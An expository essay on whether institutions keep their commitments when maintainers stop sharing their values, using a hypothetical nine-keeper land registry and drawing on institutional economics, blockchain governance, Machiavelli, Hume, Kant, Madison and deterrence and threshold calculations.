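# Can an Institution Keep Its Values When Its Maintainers Do Not Share Them?

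## The question, and what "robust" means in it

Some institutions exist mainly to uphold commitments, such as keeping records open, preventing changes to past entries, keeping private letters private, and letting anyone leave with their property. The people who run these institutions retire, die or lose elections, and their successors may not care about the commitments. Political and institutional theorists ask whether the commitments can survive such a change, and since the late 1990s people who write about software have asked this too.

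Suppose a public land registry has nine keepers. It records who owns each plot in a district, and it makes four promises. Anyone may read the records. No keeper may alter a past entry, so keepers add corrections as new entries beside the old ones. Letters between the registry and a landowner stay private. Any owner may take away certified copies of their entries and rely on them elsewhere, in a court or at a rival registry. The nine founders believed in all four promises. Thirty years later, they have all gone. Of the present nine keepers, two share the founders' views, two think open records help burglars, one would change an entry for money, and four have no opinion. Does a farmer whose title dates from the founders' time still have good reason to trust the registry?

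Each of the four promises is a commitment, a specific thing that the institution undertakes to keep true. A maintainer is anyone whose continued work or consent keeps an institution running. The nine keepers are maintainers, and so are the technician who backs up the files and the judge who accepts a certified copy as proof.

### Rules, or a pattern of behaviour

Scholars use the word "institution" in two ways. Most start from the economist Douglass North's *Institutions* (1991), which defines institutions as "humanly devised constraints" on political, economic and social life. These constraints can be formal, such as constitutions, laws and property rights, or informal, such as taboos, customs and codes of conduct. By this definition, the registry consists of its rulebook and customs, and the keepers are players who come and go. One could tell whether the registry has outlived its founders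 by checking whether its rules are still the same.

A rule can remain law after everyone has lost interest in it. Hindriks and Guala (2014), in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, mention a French law of 1799 that forbade women to wear trousers. Ten ministers proposed repealing it in May 2010, long after anyone had tried to apply it. Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions*, describe the speed limit of 65 miles an hour on Massachusetts highways, which everybody knows and nearly everybody breaks. The police sometimes stop a car doing 85 but never one doing 68. A driver can't learn from the statute which limit people actually observe, or why they observe it instead of the legal one.

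The rival account starts from behaviour and treats an institution as an equilibrium, a pattern in which each person does best by playing their part, given that they expect the others to play theirs. Hindriks and Guala give the example of two people who want to use the same plot of land. If both use it, they fight and each gets 0. If only one uses it, the user gets 2 and the other gets 1. If neither uses it, each gets 1. Neither has a special reason to yield until they settle on a signal both can see, such as who got there first. The rule "use it if you came first, otherwise keep off" then sustains itself, because a latecomer who uses the plot anyway gets 0 instead of 1, and a first-comer who keeps off gets 1 instead of 2. If each comes first half the time, each averages 1.5.

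The rule works even if neither of them believes in property, but it does depend on what they want. If one of them likes fighting enough that a clash is worth 1.5 to her, she will barge in every time. The other then does better to keep off every time, even when he came first, so the rule no longer holds even though nobody repealed it.

Hindriks and Guala combine the two accounts. They argue that institutions are rules in equilibrium, meaning stable patterns that the participants can also put into words. Because people can state their rule, they can teach it to a newcomer or propose a different one. Males of the butterfly *Pararge aegeria* hold patches of sunlight on much the same first-come basis as the two farmers, but they cannot switch to another arrangement. In this combined sense, an institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and expectations that governs what people do, together with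 the people who carry it out.

The last part of that definition makes the farmer's question awkward. If the registry consists partly of what its keepers do and expect of each other, one cannot replace the keepers and leave the registry unchanged. The political scientist Randall Calvert, whom Greif and Kingston quote, wrote that there is "no separate animal that we can identify as an institution". Greif's own definition is milder. It treats an institution as a system of beliefs, norms and expectations that no one person controls but everybody together does. That seems more useful. A single new keeper is constrained by eight colleagues who would report a forged entry, but if all nine keepers are new, whether anyone reports forgeries is up to them.

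Relying on courts raises the same problem, since courts have maintainers too. Greif and Kingston make this objection to the economist Yoram Barzel's theory of the state, in which people set up a means of overthrowing a bad ruler before they create the ruler. They object that Barzel assumes this means will work when needed.

### Robust against what?

Hindriks (2021), in *Institutions and their strength*, proposes a measure of an institution's strength. An institution is strong if people would keep complying with its rules under harder conditions, so a rule can be on the verge of collapse even while people comply with it. His example is an exam honour code. Cheating is worth 20 to a student and honesty 10, so the code needs a weight of more than 10 to keep students honest. At one university, fear of sanctions contributes 4 and students' own regard for the code contributes 2. The code's strength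 is therefore 6 divided by 10, or 0.6, and cheating is common. At another university, the sanctions are the same but regard for the code contributes 8, so the strength is 1.2 and students comply.

That 1.2 applies only to the students now enrolled. If they were replaced by a cohort whose regard for the code supplied only 2, the second university would fall to 0.6 as well. A third university that reached a weight of 12 through sanctions alone would keep its 1.2 whatever its students believed, but only as long as someone kept imposing the sanctions, and that person would be a maintainer with their own values. So an institution can hold up well under pressure and still be vulnerable to a change of people.

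For the farmer's question, a commitment is "robust" if it is likely to last for a stated time, across a stated range of maintainers' values, and with a stated number of maintainers holding those values.

Robustness depends on which commitment is at stake, because the registry could leave its entries unaltered for a century while its keepers read everyone's letters. Some safeguards protect one commitment but undermine another. Publishing every document, for example, makes tampering easier to spot but ends private correspondence. Robustness depends just as much on which values the keepers hold. An indifferent keeper will probably follow whatever routine is least trouble. A corrupt one will follow it until someone offers a bribe. A keeper who thinks the commitment is wrong may work against it without being paid and accept the punishment. Keepers' beliefs about other people's values matter too.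 Hindriks points out that a rule can be in force even if nobody accepts it, provided that people think the others do. Until they learn one another's views, nine cynical keepers might all behave well because each thinks the other eight believe in the commitment.

Greif and Kingston use Elinor Ostrom's idea of a "minimum coalition", the smallest group whose agreement is enough to change a rule. In a democracy that might be a majority, and in a dictatorship the dictator alone. The size of the coalition depends on the rules for changing rules, which *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions* (Frey, Keegan and Krafft, 2019) calls the "constitutional layer". One bad appointment is enough to break the promise if any keeper can edit an entry alone, but if an edit takes five signatures, five of the nine keepers have to be bad at the same time, and the probability of that can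 be calculated.

Whether an institution can keep its values over time is a separate question from how many dissenting maintainers it can tolerate. Greif and Kingston list three conditions for an institution to perpetuate itself: what people observe must confirm their expectations, the results must not weaken the motive to comply, and newcomers must learn the pattern from those already there. A registry could easily keep its commitment despite one dishonest keeper and still lose it over thirty years if each intake trained the next a little less strictly.

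"The registry is robust" is therefore too vague to be true or false. Evidence could support or undermine a more specific statement, such as "Nobody will alter a past entry in the next thirty years, even if any four of the nine keepers would take a bribe to do it." Neither statement implies that the commitment is good. Hindriks notes that strength is a vice in an institution that exploits or oppresses people.

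### Four ways to lose a commitment

The simplest way is to change the rule. The keepers vote, by the proper procedure, to let themselves amend old entries. *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change* (Muthoo and Shepsle, 2017) gives the example of the American constitutional amendment that lifted the bar on taxing incomes once the national government needed more revenue. Such a change ends the particular commitment, but whether it counts as a failure is disputed, since an institution may be better for being able to correct itself.

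Maintainers can also leave the rule in place and ignore it. In 1890 the Democratic minority in the US House of Representatives was blocking business by refusing to answer to their names, so that too few members counted as present for a vote. The Speaker, Thomas Reed, told the clerk to count them anyway, though no rule allowed it. In 1881 the Speaker of the British House of Commons, Henry Brand, had cut off a debate that Irish members were prolonging, also without authority. Neither man suffered for it, because each had what Muthoo and Shepsle call a decisive coalition behind him, and within weeks both chambers rewrote their rules to permit what the Speaker had done.

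Reinterpretation changes what a rule covers without changing its wording. The US Constitution gives the national government power over commerce between the states. Muthoo and Shepsle write that as the economy grew more complex, the accepted meaning of such commerce widened, at the expense of the states' own powers. At the registry, reinterpretation might begin when a keeper decides that correcting a misspelt name is not "altering" an entry. A few years later, keepers might treat moving a misplaced boundary as the same kind of correction.

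In the remaining case, everyone obeys the rule but it no longer serves its purpose. Officials who must publish the minutes of their meetings start making decisions by telephone. The keepers of the registry discuss a disputed boundary in the corridor and record only the outcome, in one line. The records are all still open, but they no longer contain what a reader would want to know. This may be the hardest failure to catch, because an auditor who compares the keepers' conduct with the rule's wording finds no breach. To see the problem, she has to know what the rule was for, and the keepers may well dispute that.

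### Where a value can be lodged

If the maintainers' own convictions are unreliable, a founder will want to put the commitment somewhere else. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) names four constraints on behaviour: law, norms, markets and architecture. The state enforces law by threatening punishment after the fact. A community enforces norms by punishing people with disapproval or exclusion, and people who have absorbed a norm also restrain themselves. Markets constrain through price. Architecture is the built world, and in computing it is code, the software and hardware that make some actions possible and others impossible. Markets and architecture constrain people at the moment they act. Lessig gives the example of a brick wall, which stops people from walking through it instead of punishing them later.

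A value can be built into several of these places at once. In Lessig's example, a government that wants less smoking can ban it, tax it, pay for advertisements against it or order manufacturers to reduce the nicotine. The registry's promise never to alter an entry could likewise rest on a criminal statute, on the contempt of fellow keepers, on the fees that a distrusted registry would lose to its rival, or on bound volumes with numbered pages, which make a missing page obvious. These supports depend on people to different degrees. The contempt lasts only as long as there are keepers who feel it, and the statute works only if a prosecutor is willing to enforce it. The bound volumes work regardless of what anyone believes, until someone replaces them.

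Lessig insisted on that last point for software. He argued that code has no fixed nature, and that the programmers who chose its features, or a government, can choose others. *Regulation by Software*, a 2005 law review note, objects to treating code as a kind of architecture and lists four traits that set software apart: it works by rigid rules, it can be opaque to the people it governs, they cannot ignore it, and it can fail suddenly. A keeper can disregard a statute, but cannot edit an old entry if the software offers no way to do so. If that is right, good software blocks one of the four ways of losing a commitment but not the other three.

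Blockchains are the most ambitious attempt to put commitments into code. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep under common rules for adding entries. The operators who check and add entries are called validators, or miners on some networks. Each can hold a full copy, so old entries are hard to undo. A smart contract is a program on the ledger that runs as written when its conditions are met, such as releasing a payment on a certain date. People who disagree about the rules can fork the ledger by copying its software or records and continuing under different rules, so that one ledger becomes two with a shared past. At the registry, a landowner who leaves with certified copies is using exit, while four keepers who take a complete set of the books and open an office across the street have forked it. Forks can repair damage as well as cause it. *Crypto's Three-Body Problem*,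 an Other Internet essay that applies Lessig's scheme to blockchains, says that users recover their money after a theft only if an overwhelming majority backs a fork that restores it. A majority of that size could presumably rewrite other entries too.

The same essay describes a case in which everyone obeyed the code but its purpose was defeated. Many artists sold digital works as tokens whose smart contracts paid them a small fee on every resale. Traders found that they could avoid the fee by wrapping a token inside another smart contract, selling the wrapper and unwrapping the token afterwards. Two new marketplaces built this in, and the largest existing one then made the fee optional to keep its customers. In another case, the commitment was a norm that the code did not contain. Token holders of ENS, a naming service for blockchain users, voted on whether to remove a director over an old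 tweet. Many expected the director to abstain. The director, who cast more delegated votes than anyone else, voted against removal, and without those votes the motion would have passed.

People who have thought about the farmer's problem give five main answers. Some hold that a commitment lasts only while the maintainers share the values behind it. Jarrad Hope and Peter Ludlow raise this concern about blockchains in their book *Farewell to Westphalia*. One chapter, according to Logos Network's *Blockchain Governance Has Limits*, discusses the limits of "trustless" systems. Others hold that well-made rules can get indifferent or selfish maintainers to act as they should. A third group thinks software might make a breach impossible, or at least impossible to hide. Advocates of exit would rather protect the people than the institution, by making sure that anyone can leave with their records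 and property intact. Some reject the aim itself, because they think later maintainers should stay free to change what the founders decided.

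## The view that commitments last only while maintainers hold them

Hope and Ludlow (2025) give a full recent defence of this view in *Farewell to Westphalia*. Hope co-founded the messaging app Status and was an early contributor to the Ethereum blockchain, and Ludlow is a philosopher. They want communities that run on blockchains to take over much of the work of nation states, including keeping land records. But in their last chapter they argue that no technology can guarantee a value if the people who maintain the technology do not share that value, because "people are part of the technology stack", the layers of equipment and software on which a service depends.

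Hope and Ludlow begin with machines that few people think of as political. Radar and computers keep aircraft apart only because air traffic controllers use them for that purpose. A car is safe on a two-way road only if drivers stay out of the oncoming lane. Chip designers could build in a fatal flaw, and mechanics could replace new parts with old ones. People seldom worry about such things because they rarely happen. Hope and Ludlow think that creatures with different values might be unable to run the same machines.

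Their example closest to the farmer's question is Bitcoin, the first blockchain currency, whose rules cap the supply at 21 million coins. The developers and miners could drop that limit without hacking the system, and a generation from now, public pressure might persuade them to do so for the good of society.

### From code to people

One can set out the argument in seven steps.

1. A commitment holds on a blockchain only if the code is sound, the operators go on running it and the facts that enter it are true.
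2. People write the code, review it, run it and supply it with facts.
3. Any of these people can break the commitment, by mistake or on purpose.
4. Software can check their work, but other people write and run that software, so every chain of checks ends with people.
5. A "trustless" system therefore spreads trust over many people and does not remove it.
6. Those people will go on doing their part only if they value what the commitment protects.
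7. So no technology can guarantee a commitment that its maintainers do not value.

Hope and Ludlow give examples of each kind of dependence. Programmers leave bugs in the code. Operators can agree to fork the ledger and undo past entries, as most of Ethereum's did in 2016 to reverse a theft, so immutability is "entirely a matter of trusting other humans not to fork it". Investors who cannot read code rely on computer scientists to review it, and a crook can bribe a computer scientist as he can an accountant. A smart contract may release a payment when a truckload of orange juice concentrate arrives, but somebody has to report that it arrived unadulterated.

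*Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019), a general introduction, gives a similar list. Users trust developers to write sound software, and they trust one another not to collude secretly to gain more than half of the power to create blocks. Users who don't keep a full copy of the ledger also trust the operators to process transactions fairly. Finally, users trust the cryptography, which may have unintended flaws. Such a flaw would defeat even honest maintainers, so some of the trust users place in the system doesn't depend on anyone's values.

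Hope and Ludlow imagine replacing the people with robots that pick the oranges, make the concentrate and drive the trucks. Somebody would still have to review the code in every robot. Programmers could write a second set of programs to test the first, and a third to test the second, but wherever they stopped, they would be relying on whoever wrote the last set.

Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, described a version of this regress long before blockchains, in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, published in 1984. He shows why reading a program may not reveal what it does. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into the binary code that a machine runs. The compiler is itself a program, and programmers use the old compiler to build the new one. Thompson adds two hidden pieces of code to a compiler. The first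 inserts a secret way in whenever someone compiles the login command, which checks users' passwords. The second inserts both pieces whenever someone compiles a new compiler. He compiles this once, installs the result as the official compiler and deletes both pieces from the source. Anyone who then uses the installed compiler to build a new one from the clean source gets a corrupt compiler, and a reviewer who reads every line of the source finds nothing. Thompson concludes, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

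Thompson's example supports the fourth step well but the sixth much less, because users need only honesty and competence from a compiler's makers. A programmer might think open land records are a nuisance and still deliver a clean compiler.

### Two levels of values

Hope and Ludlow separate the values a community pursues in its own life (level one) from the values people need to keep the shared system running (level two). They do not ask everyone to agree about how to live.

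For level one, Hope and Ludlow borrow a list from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who surveyed more than 25,000 people in 44 countries. They report that he found 56 universal values and sorted them into ten groups: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Communities rank these values differently. One may put family above kindness to strangers, while another may do the reverse. Hope and Ludlow want the technology to serve any such ranking.

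The level-two values are decentralisation, self-sovereignty (a community's control over its own affairs), security and privacy. Concretely, Hope and Ludlow want maintainers to care about open government, unalterable records, private communication and the ability to leave. These are nearly the same as the land registry's four promises. A devout village and a secular town could both use that registry without agreeing about religion or family, as long as both wanted past entries left unchanged.

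This makes the demand for shared values much easier to meet, though the two levels can conflict. Members of a community that puts obedience first may regard anyone who leaves as a deserter. Hope and Ludlow expect some communities to insist that only one ranking of values, perhaps a religious one, is valid, and to oppose decentralisation for that reason.

Hope and Ludlow's remedy is education. They say that level-two values do not appear by themselves, and that people have a responsibility to instil them in their own communities and in others. Lessons would cover the values and the basic workings of the technology, such as how people can cooperate without a central authority. Anyone who wanted to study the code should be able to. They add that this education does not have to be compulsory or universal.

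But teachers are maintainers too. If the keepers of the registry have lost interest in open records, they are unlikely to train their successors to care about them, and a school to train the trainers would need staff of its own. Hope and Ludlow's remedy therefore leads to the same regress they find in software. They offer no data on whether institutions pass their values on in practice.

### Laws and customs

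This view dates back at least to the 1510s, when Machiavelli wrote in *Discourses on the First Decade of Titus Livius* that good customs need good laws to support them, and that people won't respect laws without good customs. He thought no law or institution could restrain universal corruption.

He illustrates this with two Roman rules that stopped working well as the Romans changed, although nobody had to break or reword them. The first gave Rome's highest offices only to men who sought them. Early on, only those who thought themselves worthy came forward, because rejection was a disgrace. Later the men with the most influence sought office, and deserving men without influence held back out of fear. The second rule let any tribune propose a law and any citizen speak for or against it, which worked well until only the powerful made proposals and nobody dared to oppose them.

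Machiavelli's examples are more informative than the warning about the Bitcoin limit because they explain how a change in people can reverse the effect of a fixed rule. For example, a registry might let any keeper volunteer to inspect the old volumes. The careful keepers volunteer while the keepers are honest, but once bribes are common, the volunteers may be the ones with something to hide.

Machiavelli thought a corrupt city could hardly ever recover. Laws could help only if one person had enough authority to make everybody obey them, and that person would eventually die. Thebes, for example, kept a free government while the general Epaminondas lived and lost it when he died. Gradual reform needed someone who could spot trouble early and convince people who had not yet felt it. Sudden reform meant seizing power by violence. Machiavelli thought good men would rarely do that, and bad men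 who did would rarely use the power well.

Even so, he thought that institutions mattered as well as values. He says that Rome, once corrupt, needed new institutions to suit its worse citizens, which implies that some institutions cope with bad people better than others. He also praises France, where he thought the people lived securely only because the king had to follow the laws in everything except arms and money.

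In *The Spirit of Liberty*, the American judge Learned Hand (1944) told a crowd in New York's Central Park that Americans perhaps rested too much hope on constitutions, laws and courts. He was speaking at a wartime ceremony attended by some 150,000 new citizens (Smith, 2021, *Learned Hand’s Spirit of Liberty*). Hand said that liberty lies in people's hearts and that when it dies there, "no constitution, no law, no court can save it". While it lives there, he added, it needs none of them. He offered no cases to support these claims.

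Hand's second claim is hard to accept, because nine keepers who all loved the registry's promises would still misfile papers and disagree about what counts as a correction, and they would need rules for both. His description of the value itself is more useful. He described the spirit of liberty as one that is not too sure it is right and that weighs other people's interests without bias. People who disagree about religion or politics can share that attitude, much as they can share Hope and Ludlow's level-two values.

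The sociologist Philip Selznick studied how organisations lose their values in practice. Besharov and Khurana (2012), in *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands*, retell his best-known case, the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the US Congress created in 1933 to build power and navigation works in a poor region. Its leaders chose to run their farm programme through local agencies. This choice looked like an administrative detail, and it won the Authority the political support it needed to survive. But it also tied the Authority to fairly prosperous farmers. The Authority began to defend their interests and ended up opposing conservation policies that Congress had meant it to promote. Selznick argued that leaders can do this with good intentions, which would mean that a commitment can be lost while the people in charge still believe in it.

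In a later book, Selznick wrote that an organisation becomes an institution when people value it "beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand". AcaWiki's summary of the book, *Leadership in administration*, gives his test as whether members would throw a structure away once it became less efficient. A keeper who would scrap the registry's bound volumes as soon as someone offered a cheaper system regards them as a tool, while one who hesitates because the volumes make tampering obvious has some attachment to the commitment.

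According to Besharov and Khurana, Selznick thought that a young organisation needs a core of members who already hold its values, and that its leaders must shield the people closest to those values from pressure for efficiency. Besharov and Khurana describe American liberal arts colleges that merged their admissions and financial aid offices and tied aid to enrolment and financial targets. The aid officers, who had traditionally guarded equal access, lost their independence, and the commitment to equal access suffered. Selznick thought that in an older organisation, explicit goals, rules and lines of authority make the core members' personal inclinations matter less, and the wider membership gradually absorbs the values. On this account, rules can partly replace personal commitment, but only after committed people have set them up.

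### What "no guarantee" leaves open

Hope and Ludlow are right that technology cannot guarantee a commitment against its maintainers, but shared values cannot guarantee one either. Maintainers who share the values still write faulty code, and the leaders in Selznick's case undermined their own purpose. They can also give in to threats. Hope and Ludlow put the number of Ethereum nodes, the computers that run the network, at about 6,500, and compare this with the roughly 6,000 alleged violent criminals and gang members whom the FBI and local police arrested in one summer. A determined government could pressure every operator to block certain payments, and even an operator who cares deeply about privacy might comply to stay out of prison.

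Neither technology nor belief offers certainty, so a safeguard should be judged by how much it improves the odds with the same maintainers in place. Hope and Ludlow themselves say that it can improve them. If the farm, the trucking firm, the factory and the shop each record the orange juice as it passes, a fraudster has to get all of them to lie. Each extra record makes a false report less likely, though never impossible. If five checkers each have a one in ten chance of lying, and they decide independently, the chance that all five lie is one in 100,000. The checks still depend on people, but the farmer has much better reason to rely on five of them than on one.

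A defender of the view could reply that the five decisions are not independent. One firm may employ all the checkers, or one official may threaten them all. Most importantly, a change of generation can alter everybody's outlook at once. If there is a one-in-twenty chance that, over thirty years, opinion shifts so far that none of the five would see anything wrong with a false record, then the risk is about one in twenty, and fifty more checkers from the same generation would not reduce it. In the Bitcoin example, too, the developers and miners would abandon the limit because they had come to agree that they should. Extra checks that work well against a few bad maintainers therefore give little protection against a general change of mind.

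The argument is weakest at its sixth step, which claims that people do their part only if they value what the commitment protects. Hope and Ludlow's own account of Chainlink, a service that supplies smart contracts with outside facts, counts against this claim. The people who report the facts put down deposits and can lose them if they report falsely. Even someone who cares nothing for truth therefore has a reason to report the right football score, so a system can depend on people's actions without requiring them to share its values.

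### How many maintainers, and which ones

Hope and Ludlow concede that their project could survive "a handful" of communities that oppose its values, but say it would collapse if everyone did. They do not say how many opponents would endanger it. They explain the tolerance by calling the project Byzantine fault tolerant, a term for computer networks that keep working while some of their members fail or send false information. Engineers can calculate how many faulty machines such a network can tolerate, but communities are harder to count. On Ethereum, an operator's chance of choosing the next block rises with the value of the assets they have staked, or put down as a deposit, so one rich hostile community might do more damage than fifty poor ones.

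Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, has a more precise way to compare such cases. In *Do Trust Models Deserve Their Title*, HackerNoon's repost of his essay, he defines trust as any assumption about how other people will behave. He then asks how many people have to behave as expected, out of how many, what motives they need to do so, and how badly the system fails if they don't.

Each of the registry's promises needs a different number of keepers to uphold it. Under the five-signature rule, an entry is safe as long as five keepers refuse to sign. If all nine can read the private letters, all nine have to be discreet, and nobody can undo a leak. If any one keeper can issue a certified copy, a landowner needs only one who is willing, and a refusal from another only delays her briefly. So the view that maintainers must share the values is nearly true for the letters and far from true for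 the copies, even though the same nine people handle both. The founders could reduce the number of keepers who have to be discreet by giving only two of them the key to the letters.

Some maintainers also matter far more than others. *Decentralization* (2025), a survey of people who run blockchain nodes, quotes an earlier description of Bitcoin's code as dependent on "a small core of highly skilled developers". Buterin has little formal control over Ethereum, but Hope and Ludlow find it impossible to believe that it could have replaced its miners with validators who stake deposits if he had opposed the change. Machiavelli thought that forty or fifty citizens direct affairs in any republic and that most of the others want only to live in safety. If that is roughly right, thousands of indifferent operators may do no harm while a few dozen influential people hold the values, but the commitment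 would be at risk if those few dozen changed their minds.

On this restated view, a commitment fails when too many maintainers in the positions that matter stop valuing it and have no other reason to keep it. This is a much weaker claim than that only shared values preserve commitments, since rules and software can still do much to preserve them. It is most convincing when applied to people who control the safeguards themselves, such as those who could abolish the penalty for altering an entry.

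## The view that rules can work without shared values

A long tradition in political thought holds that people can do their part in an institution without valuing what it protects. Its followers would tell the registry's founders to expect keepers who care only about themselves, and to arrange the work so that even such keepers would rather leave old entries alone.

### Designing for knaves

The tradition's best-known maxim comes from the philosopher David Hume. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), he argued that anyone designing a government should assume that every man is a knave who acts only for private gain, and should use that private interest to make him serve the public. Otherwise, people's liberty and property would depend on their rulers' goodwill, which Hume regarded as no security at all.

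Hume admitted it was strange that the maxim that everyone is a knave could be "true in politics" but "false in fact", and he gave two reasons for it. People who would be ashamed to cheat for themselves will cheat for a party, because their own side approves and they soon learn to ignore the other side. Assemblies also decide by majority, so once most members act out of self-interest, the whole body acts as if it had no honest members. If six selfish keepers can carry a vote at the registry, the three honest ones cannot change the result.

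Hume's main example is the British House of Commons. It controlled the government's money, and the king's power to refuse laws had become little more than a formality, so the House could have taken the Crown's remaining powers one at a time. Hume thought it held back because the Crown had so many offices to give out that most members stood to lose more as individuals than they would gain from a stronger House. He accepted that people might call this corruption. But the example does not quite fit the maxim, because some of the members were not knaves. Hume says that the Crown commanded a majority when "assisted by the honest and disinterested part of the house".

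Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that even a nation of devils could set up a state, provided they were rational. He was answering the many people who thought a republic would need a population of angels. Each devil wants general laws because they protect him, but secretly wants to exempt himself. The task is to set their selfish inclinations against one another, so that they behave in public as though they had none. Kant expected good morals to follow from a good constitution, so he did not think anybody had to improve the devils first. Learned Hand, by contrast, thought that no constitution could save liberty once it had died in people's hearts.

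Kant judged constitutions by how they handle succession. Titus and Marcus Aurelius were among Rome's best emperors, but their successors were Domitian and Commodus. Having good rulers therefore proves nothing about the form of government. Kant thought a good constitution would have kept both successors out, because people knew early on that they were unfit. By the same reasoning, the farmer would learn little from thirty years of honest keepers about how the registry will do under dishonest ones.

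Kant insisted that a solution for devils must exist, but he did not work one out. His devils also agree that they would rather live under laws than without them, so his scheme does not cover a devil who wants the state to collapse.

In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison describes the design of the proposed US Constitution. Each branch needs the legal means to resist the others, and its members need personal motives to use them. An ambitious senator defends the Senate's powers because they are also his own. Madison called this supplying, "by opposite and rival interests, the defect of better motives". To keep the branches independent, he wanted the members of each to have as little say as possible in appointing the others, and no control over their pay. He made an exception for the appointment of judges, because they need special qualifications and, since they hold office permanently, soon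 stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them.

Madison also relied on the number of factions in a large country. One faction can easily form a majority in a small society, and he expected such majorities to oppress people repeatedly in Rhode Island if it were left to itself. In a large country with many interests and religious sects, an unjust majority would have to unite groups that want different things. He rejected the alternative of a hereditary ruler independent of all factions, because that ruler might take the oppressors' side.

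Rivalry protects a commitment only if some official gains by defending it. A legislature will resist a president who tries to make laws alone, but both may find it convenient to keep their minutes secret. The founders of the registry would have to give somebody a personal stake in open records, for example by paying an inspector for each wrongly withheld document they find.

### The case for assuming the worst

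In "Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis," a chapter of *The Reason of Rules* (1985), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan defend Hume's maxim by comparing a constitution to a contract with a builder. A customer who has to pay a large sum in advance would not hire a builder she thought was a crook. Her lawyer still drafts the contract as though the builder were a crook, because the contract is meant to protect her if he turns out to be one.

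They also argue that a designer who plans for the average person will make the rules too weak. They imagine that half of all monopolists hold back output to raise their profits and the other half produce as much as competing firms would. The loss to society grows with the square of the shortfall in output. In illustrative units, a selfish firm that produces 10 units too few causes a loss of 100 and a public-spirited firm causes none, so the average loss is 50. A designer who started from the average shortfall of 5 units would expect a loss of 25, half the true figure.

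The argument applies to the registry only if harm there also grows faster than misconduct. It probably does for forged entries, because a court can sort out two disputed titles, but no buyer can rely on any entry when forgeries are common. A keeper who is merely slow to answer letters does harm roughly in proportion to the delay, so in that case the average keeper is a fair guide to the overall harm.

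A few selfish people can also make others act selfishly. In one of Brennan and Buchanan's examples, a mildly generous person gives up one dollar by cooperating with a partner who also cooperates, and twenty dollars if the partner doesn't. She can't tell which kind she has met, so she cooperates only if she expects about 90% of partners to cooperate. By that standard, a keeper who suspected one of eight colleagues of being selfish would start acting selfishly too. Brennan and Buchanan add that the people who most want power over others will compete hardest for it, so office-holders may be worse than the average citizen.

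Rules designed to restrain knaves also restrain honest officials. A balanced-budget rule stops reckless politicians from running up debts, but it may also stop far-sighted ones from steadying the economy. Brennan and Buchanan accept that the value of such rules depends on how selfish people are. A later article, *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Choice*, rejects their whole case and argues that every existing defence of the self-interest assumption fails, including the argument from increasing costs. Another worry is that treating honest people as suspects makes them less honest, which researchers have tested in experiments on penalties.

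A design that deters keepers no matter how greedy they are could still fail against a keeper who believes that open records help burglars, because she may tamper with the records even if doing so leaves her worse off.

### Making a breach cost more than it pays

The simplest way to control a knave is to give him something to lose. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, takes the basic rule from a 1974 paper by the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler. An official who can profit from abusing his position must stand to lose rewards worth at least that profit divided by the chance that somebody discovers the abuse. Put the other way round, he keeps the rule if

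gain from the breach ≤ chance of detection × value of staying in office.

Suppose a keeper earns 20,000 dollars a year more at the registry than she could elsewhere. She values a dollar received in a year at 90 cents today, a dollar received in two years at 81 cents, and so on. If she expects to stay indefinitely, the extra pay is worth 20,000 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …), or 180,000 dollars, to her today. With a 50% chance of detection followed by dismissal, she will refuse any bribe up to 90,000 dollars, even if she doesn't care about land records.

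The result changes a good deal with the keeper's circumstances.

| Keeper's situation | Value of future office | Chance of detection | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects to stay indefinitely | 180,000 | 50% | 90,000 |
| The same, with weaker auditing | 180,000 | 10% | 18,000 |
| Doubts that the registry will last, so counts next year at 0.6 | 30,000 | 50% | 15,000 |
| Has one more year to serve | 18,000 | 50% | 9,000 |

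With weaker auditing, the registry would have to raise the premium from 20,000 to 100,000 a year to keep deterring a bribe of 90,000. The third row matters most for an institution in decline. Once keepers suspect that the registry will close, their posts are worth less to them, so they will accept smaller bribes. The forgeries that follow make closure more likely.

Becker and Stigler proposed that each official put down a bond on appointment and get it back at retirement if no evidence of misconduct has turned up. Even a keeper in her last year would then have the whole bond to lose. But the founders would have to find candidates who could afford the bond, and somebody would have to decide honestly who had forfeited it.

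### Requiring more signatures

Deterrence fails when one keeper gets a large enough offer. The founders can protect against this by requiring several keepers to act together. Suppose they raise the number of signatures needed to alter an entry from five to six, and each of the nine keepers has a 0.2 probability of being willing to sign a corrupt alteration, independently of the others. The chance that exactly six are willing is 84 × 0.2⁶ × 0.8³, where 84 is the number of ways to choose six keepers from nine. Adding the chances for seven, eight and nine gives a total of about 0.3%, compared with 20% for a single keeper with sole control.

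The protection weakens quickly as the keepers get worse. If each keeper is willing with probability 0.5, at least six are willing about 25% of the time. At a probability of 0.8, this rises to about 91%.

It also depends heavily on the keepers being independent of one another. Suppose there is a nine-in-ten chance that every keeper stays at 0.2, and a one-in-ten chance that opinion in the district turns and moves all nine to 0.8. The average probability is then 0.26. If the nine keepers decided separately at that rate, at least six would be willing about 1.2% of the time. Because they change together, it happens about 9.4% of the time, nearly eight times as often. An auditor who estimated each keeper's honesty correctly, one at a time, would miss most of the danger. A partial remedy, suggested by Madison's preference for many separate interests, is to draw the keepers from different towns,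 trades and parties so that one change of opinion is less likely to reach them all.

High thresholds also make honest work harder. If a legitimate correction needs six signatures too, four lazy or hostile keepers can block every correction.

Hope and Ludlow borrowed the term Byzantine fault tolerance for their project from computing, where it refers to solving a closely related problem. A group must agree on a single record even though up to f of its members may do anything, including lie, stay silent or tell different people different things. Computer scientists have shown that if the others cannot tell a silent member from a slow one, the smallest group that can do this has 3f + 1 members. Nine keepers can therefore cope with two faulty colleagues, which takes seven members, but not with three, which takes ten.

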